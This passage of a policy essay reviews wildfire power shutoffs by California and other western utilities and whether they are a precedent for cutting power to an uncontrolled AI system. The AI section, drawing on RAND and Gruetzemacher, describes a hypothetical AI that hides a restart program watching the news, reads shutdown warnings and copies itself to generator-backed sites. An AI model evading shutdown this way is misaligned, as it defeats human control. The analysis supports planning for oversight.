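Direct meetings had some advantages over a hearing. They started within four weeks and dealt with future shutoffs, while a hearing might have spent a year or more on past ones. But the Center and the local governments had no part in the meetings, and in December 2025 they told one of Reynolds's advisers that the Commission was pursuing enforcement in private. They described their communities' costs from the shutoffs, including generators, a resource center, and spoiled food and medicine, and asked for a process in which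 the public could take part.

Closing the proceeding also weakened outside scrutiny. California can order utilities to pay groups that contribute to the Commission's decisions. With no open case, the Center could not be paid for reading Edison's reports on individual shutoffs, so it stopped commenting on them. It later asked for $88,738.75 for its work on the dispute. In May 2026 Commissioner John Reynolds proposed paying $8,333.25, mostly because the Center's requests for a hearing had failed. A group with little money would have good reason not to bring a similar challenge.

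The Center therefore got much of what it wanted from Edison, though not in the way it wanted. Edison now has a public plan and deadlines, which the Center had said were missing. Edison did not have to answer for the January 2025 warnings at a formal hearing, and the fine approved in 2025 did not cover them. Alice Reynolds's letter left the Commission free to penalize Edison later.

### The shutoffs of 2026

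PG&E's first shutoffs of 2026 were small. The one that began on May 17 affected 4,700 customers in 15 counties, according to PG&E. Another followed on June 10, and the July shutoff affected 5,186 customers. On September 12, thousands more lost power in northern California, according to CBS News' *Thousands lose power in Northern California as PG&E begins public safety shutoffs*.

PG&E cut power twice within a week in October. After the first shutoff, over the weekend of October 10, it warned that it might cut power again in more than two dozen counties, mostly in northern and central California, and that the shutoffs could continue through Saturday (DiGangi, 2026, *PG&E warns of more shutoffs as fire conditions continue threatening California grid*). The second shutoff began midweek and left nearly 70,000 customers without power, according to CBS News' *Nearly 70,000 PG&E customers lose power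 across California amid fire concerns*. That is roughly 175,000 people, and almost as many customers as PG&E cut off in all of 2021.

On October 15, the second day of the shutoff, some customers in the San Francisco Bay Area learned that they might get their power back sooner than expected (Gary, 2026, *PG&E safety power shutoff enters day 2*). Farther south, San Luis Obispo County was still trying to recover a week later. *SLO County attempts rebound after PG&E’s power shutoff* (Rajagopal, 2026) covers an apartment complex for older people in Nipomo, customers' claims and the need for backup generators.

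### Compared with 2019

The October 2026 shutoff was about a tenth the size of PG&E's first mass shutoff, in October 2019.

| | October 2019 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers cut off in the largest shutoff | 967,700 | Nearly 70,000 |
| Counties | 36 (forecast) | More than 24 (forecast) |
| Customers affected by two storms in a row | About 400,000 | About 3,000 (forecast) |

PG&E expected the 2026 shutoff to reach roughly two thirds as many counties as the largest one in 2019, but it cut off only about 7 percent as many customers. The company may have become better at switching off only the dangerous parts of its network. The wind may also have been weaker or more local, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to PG&E's improvements.

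The last row may matter most to customers, because a household that loses power twice in a week has little time to restock food or recharge medical batteries. When the second shutoff began on October 29, 2019, about 400,000 customers who had lost power in the first storm were still without it, according to a PG&E statement republished by News Quantified. Before the second shutoff of October 2026, PG&E expected that only about 3,000 of the customers cut off in the first one would lose power again, according to CBS News' *PG&E eyes another Northern California power shutoff after weekend PSPS* (2026).

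PG&E's warnings have improved too, at least in small shutoffs. In July 2026, 16 of the 5,186 customers who lost power got no notice, or about 0.3 percent, compared with roughly 3 percent in the two biggest shutoffs of 2019. However, 5,000 customers are much easier to reach than 700,000. PG&E's website also failed in 2019 because so many people needed it at once, and such a small shutoff doesn't show whether it would fail again.

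Edison had seven years of practice, more switches and better forecasts when it began its largest shutoff in January 2025, but it still drew the same kind of complaints about missed warnings that PG&E faced in 2019. That is a reason for caution about PG&E's improvements, because PG&E has not had to manage a shutoff on the scale of 2019 since it made most of them.

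## What the shutoffs are a precedent for

Other utilities in the western United States have adopted California's practice for the same purpose, to keep their lines from starting wildfires. Portland General Electric, in Oregon, cut power to about 5,000 customers near Mount Hood during a windstorm over the Labor Day weekend of 2020. In September 2022 it cut power to about 30,000.

### Colorado in December 2025

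Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electric utility, warned on December 16, 2025, that it would probably cut power the next day. Gusts on December 17 exceeded 90 mph. By 8 p.m., about 120,000 customers had no power, according to Xcel Energy's *Restoration work begins following Public Safety Power Shutoff, weather-related outages* (2025). The shutoff accounted for about 50,000 of them and storm damage for another 68,500. Some of the 50,000 would probably have lost power even without the shutoff.

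Xcel cut power again on December 19. The company usually keeps the power on for lines that serve only urban areas, because cities have watered lawns, less to burn and faster fire crews, according to the City of Boulder's *Dec. 17 and 19, 2025, Public Safety Power Shutoffs and Related Outages*. It relies on equipment on those lines that cuts the current quickly after a fault.

The complaints resembled California's in 2019. The Colorado Sun reported that state regulators received 4,000 written comments and that one business owner told them of losing five days of business without hearing from Xcel when the power would return. Woodruff reported in *Colorado's Xcel Energy defends December power shutoffs in legislative hearing* that Xcel's Colorado president, Robert Kenney, told legislators the company was "confident that we made the right operational decision". The Colorado Public Utilities Commission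 began collecting public comments for shutoff rules only after these events, so Colorado, like California, had a mass shutoff before its regulator had settled how to run one.

### Oregon's verdicts for leaving the power on

PacifiCorp, which owns Oregon's second-largest electric utility, kept its lines on during the 2020 Labor Day windstorm despite warnings of extreme fire danger. Fires across the state that weekend killed 11 people and destroyed more than 3,000 buildings, according to OPB's *Wildfire survivors pack courtroom for PacifiCorp lawsuit* (2026). Survivors of four of the fires brought a class action.

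PacifiCorp's lawyers argued that the company had to weigh the risk of fire against the danger of cutting power across broad areas of the state. In June 2023 the jury rejected that defense and found the company grossly negligent and reckless, according to OPB's *Jury finds PacifiCorp owes more than $73 million* (2023). Later juries decided how much PacifiCorp owed other survivors. In February 2026 one of them awarded $305 million to 16 people, which took the total past $1 billion (Ehrlich, *PacifiCorp now owes over $1B in Oregon wildfires class-action lawsuit*, 2026).

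The jury considered much more than whether PacifiCorp should have cut the power, though news reports often describe the verdict as a finding that it should have. The survivors also accused the company of failing to inspect its lines, trim trees and turn off automatic reclosers. Their claims about the power covered three moments: before any line fell, after the company knew that lines were down, and after fires had started. It is much easier to blame a utility for leaving the power on in a fallen line than for declining to black out a county on the basis of a forecast.

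The verdict may not stand, because the Oregon Court of Appeals reversed it on April 8 in *James v. PacifiCorp* (2026). The court reversed because the trial judge had told jurors they could "assume that the evidence at the trial applies to all class members". Some of the fires were more than 100 miles apart, and the evidence about one did not necessarily apply to people burned out by another. The court did not hold that a utility has no duty to cut power.

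The Oregon Supreme Court heard the survivors' appeal on November 3. Many of the justices seemed to doubt that the instruction had confused the jury, since jurors had filled out a separate verdict form for each fire. On November 20 the court widened its review to all the errors PacifiCorp alleges, including whether the case should have been a class action. According to Claims Journal's *Berkshire-Owned Utility Lauds Oregon High Court's Expanded Review of Wildfire Suit* (2026), the appeal concerns $1.25 billion awarded to 201 people, an average of about $6.2 million, and new briefs are due in early 2027.

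Even an unsettled verdict of this size gives western utilities a strong reason to cut power. The awards are nearly 12 times the penalty California set for PG&E's mishandled shutoffs in 2019, and under *Gantner* Californians can't sue over a shutoff that followed the rules. A utility's lawyers could reasonably conclude that an unnecessary shutoff would cost the company less than wrongly leaving the power on.

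One of the survivors' arguments came close to holding PacifiCorp responsible for a fire it did not start. Lightning had ignited the Beachie Creek Fire weeks before it burned through the Santiam Canyon. The survivors said PacifiCorp's lines had started other fires in the canyon first, forcing out crews who might have stopped the Beachie Creek Fire. But this argument, too, depends on power lines having started a fire.

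### Where California's rules stop

A wildfire started by a power line does nearly all its harm away from the grid, to people who may not be the utility's customers. The shutoffs are therefore a precedent for cutting off one group's power partly to protect another group. They are a much weaker precedent for cutting power to stop a danger that power lines don't cause.

California's rules cover only fires that a utility's own equipment might start. The title of the California Public Utilities Commission's 2021 decision refers to "wildfire risk caused by utility infrastructure". The rules would not allow a utility to black out a town just because arsonists were active there.

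The statutes behind the shutoffs cover more than fire. Section 451 requires a utility to promote public safety and does not mention fire. According to the Commission, Edison justified its 2003 shutoff program essentially by arguing that cutting power would do less harm than a fire started by its equipment. A similar argument could be made about almost any other danger.

### Power cuts in other emergencies

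On September 13, 2018, excess pressure in Columbia Gas's pipes caused fires and explosions in Lawrence, Andover and North Andover, in the Merrimack Valley of Massachusetts. One person died and more than 20 were injured. Emergency management officials had National Grid, the local electric utility, cut power to about 18,000 customers to keep sparks from igniting leaking gas. The utility restored power about three days later, after crews had gone from building to building closing gas meters.

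National Grid's shutoff goes further than California's because the danger came from another company's gas pipes. Electricity could still have supplied the spark, though in a light switch or refrigerator motor rather than a power line. The gas was also already leaking when National Grid acted, so in that respect the shutoff was more like cutting the current after a car hits a utility pole than acting on a forecast.

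Con Edison cut power to parts of lower Manhattan as Hurricane Sandy arrived in October 2012, to protect its live underground equipment before seawater could reach it. Some researchers have proposed cutting power to stop artificial intelligence, but neither Con Edison nor California's utilities cut power to stop something that ran on it.

### Proposals to cut power to an AI system

These proposals concern an AI system that no one controls and that threatens people on a large scale. The best-known study is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the American research organization RAND. It examines three extreme responses: destroying electronics with an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI programs to fight the rogue one. Vermeer doubts that any of them would work reliably.

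The study leaves out cutting power to data centers because it considers only measures that could work worldwide. It mentions the idea once, saying that if authorities knew where the system was running, they might prefer cutting power to a group of data centers or a region over using a pulse.

Vermeer calls the collateral damage from a pulse "massive", especially to the power grid, but does not estimate deaths or costs. The study's test is whether a pulse would hurt the AI system more than it hurt people's ability to survive and respond. If the system survived, people would have destroyed the computers, communications and power supply they needed to fight it. A regional blackout would do far less permanent damage, but it should have to pass the same test.

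*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts responses into three classes by severity and puts a widespread power shutdown in the highest. Such a shutdown would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water, so Gruetzemacher would reserve it for an imminent loss of human control over the world. The figure of billions is a judgment about scale and does not come from a model of a particular blackout.

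Gruetzemacher's rule is that the danger should be at least roughly as large as the damage the response would cause. The paper also recommends that people keep physical controls, which nobody could bypass by hacking, for rapidly shutting down all large power plants and networks. It calls for stockpiles and backup systems too, partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they believe the public can survive it.

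Officials would have trouble carrying out any of this at short notice. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four crisis exercises in which current and former officials and analysts played the president's security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players learned only in the second round that AI programs were responsible. They doubted that the government could shut down all the vehicles, robots and infrastructure at risk. They wanted a list of what to unplug first, ways to shut down only the most dangerous systems, and estimates of the side effects.

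A forum post, *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, argues that cutting power is only one of many possible measures. Others include safety conditions a data center must meet before connecting to the grid, and arrangements to reduce its supply in an emergency.

### The analogy on five points

None of these works compares its proposals with California's shutoffs. The comparison below is the author's own inference.

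| | California wildfire shutoff | Merrimack Valley, 2018 | AI system out of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | Live power lines | Leaking gas that a spark could ignite | Software that needs electricity to run |
| Who decides | The utility | Emergency management officials, who had the utility cut the power | Probably a national government |
| Time for warning | Usually one to three days | Almost none | Unknown, possibly none |
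| Precision | Often one segment of a circuit | Parts of three towns | One site if its location is known, otherwise a region or more |
| What ends it | The wind drops and crews check the lines | Crews make the gas safe | Confidence that the system cannot start again |

**Source of the danger.** Cutting power stops a computer from running just as it stops a line from arcing, but the utility's responsibility is different. A utility that shuts off a dangerous line is controlling a hazard it created, and it may have to pay for any fire the line starts if left on. A utility that supplies a data center has usually done nothing dangerous.

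California lets the utility decide when to cut power. The utility knows its own lines but not the software its customers run. Gruetzemacher would require approval at the highest political level and very strong evidence, but concedes that such evidence may not arrive quickly. In Smith and colleagues' exercises, the players at first could not tell whether China, terrorists or an AI system had attacked them.

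PG&E's decisions are uncertain too, but it can use data from past outages in its models. Nobody has comparable records of AI systems escaping control, so an official would have to judge the probability of an escape largely without data.

California protects people who depend on medical equipment mainly by warning them before a shutoff. But a public warning could defeat the purpose of a shutdown aimed at an AI system, because the system might read it. Gruetzemacher describes a hidden program that monitors the news for signs that people are relaxing their controls, then restarts the AI system. Such a program could presumably also read a notice that the power would go off in 48 hours.

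If officials kept the plan secret, someone on a ventilator would have no chance to charge a battery or reach a hospital before the power went out. The harm would probably be worse than in a California shutoff of the same size, and the hospital studies from California would not predict it well.

Cutting power to a region is an imprecise way to stop computers, because sites with their own generators keep running. Hospitals and water plants did so in 2019, and large data centers generally have backup power too. A regional blackout would immediately stop traffic signals and home oxygen machines, while the computers it was meant to stop could run until their generators ran out of fuel.

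Disconnecting a single known site would leave the neighbors' power on, but someone would still have to turn off the site's generators. If the system had copied itself elsewhere, shutting down one site would not be enough.

The break-even formula for wildfire shutoffs shows how much this matters. As an invented example, suppose a regional blackout costs $1 billion and the disaster it is meant to prevent would cost $100 billion.

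| Share of the risk the blackout removes | Break-even chance of the disaster |
|---|---|
| 95% | About 1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 100% |

The first row uses PG&E's estimate for wildfire shutoffs. A blackout that left most copies of an AI system running might remove very little risk. In the last row, the blackout would barely be worth its cost even if the disaster were certain.

A utility can decide when to end a shutoff by measuring the wind and checking its lines for branches, but it is much harder to prove that no copy of a program survives on some forgotten computer. Gruetzemacher warns that restoring power too soon could bring back the original danger, and would keep each measure in place until officials had verified that the threat was gone.

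That could take weeks, far longer than a typical California shutoff. The state's records contain little information about what happens when a region runs out of generator fuel, clean water and refrigerated medicine, or about how long the public would accept a blackout with no announced end.

### The case for the analogy

California has established that a power company may deliberately cut off electricity to hundreds of thousands of people because of a forecast of fire danger, knowing that the outage will hurt some of them and that there will probably be no fire. Regulators, legislators and the state's highest court have all accepted this. If a small chance of losing one town can justify a shutoff, it is hard to see why a similar chance of a much larger disaster, whatever its cause, could not justify one too.

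The source of the danger also makes no difference to the people at risk. A family whose house burns down loses just as much whether lightning or a power line started the fire. If cutting the power would save the house in both cases, with the same harm to the neighbors, the public safety argument is equally strong.

Much of California's procedure could also be useful in other emergencies. Officials planning a power cut for any reason would need lists of people who rely on electric medical equipment, generators for water pumps, a safe way to restore power and a public report afterward. They could learn from California's failures without accepting its legal reasoning.

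### The case against it

The power to cut electricity is limited by the requirement that the danger be linked to the wires. Almost every modern danger involves electricity. If a utility could shut off anything that electricity makes possible, it could black out a neighborhood to stop a riot, or cut power to a criminal's computer or a factory it considered unsafe.

Reviewing the decision afterward would also work badly. California reviews a shutoff once crews can report fallen branches and the Commission can compare the forecast with the actual wind. If officials blacked out an area to stop an AI system, they might never learn whether the blackout had prevented anything, and they could keep much of the evidence secret. A mistaken blackout could therefore do great harm without any clear sign that it was a mistake.

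The argument that the source of the danger doesn't matter assumes that cutting power works equally well against each danger. Cutting power to a line almost always prevents it from starting a fire, but nobody has shown that a blackout would stop software that may have copied itself to sites with generators. On the present evidence, this is the argument's decisive weakness, and it would remain even if a legislature gave the government clear authority to order the blackout.

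The case for disconnecting one known site is stronger, but interruptible power contracts are a better precedent for it than wildfire shutoffs. Many utilities already offer large customers cheaper power for letting the utility interrupt their supply during a shortage. A data center's operator could accept a similar condition before connecting to the grid, along with a requirement to shut down the site's generators too. The neighbors would keep their power, and nobody would have to apply a rule meant to prevent wildfires to software.
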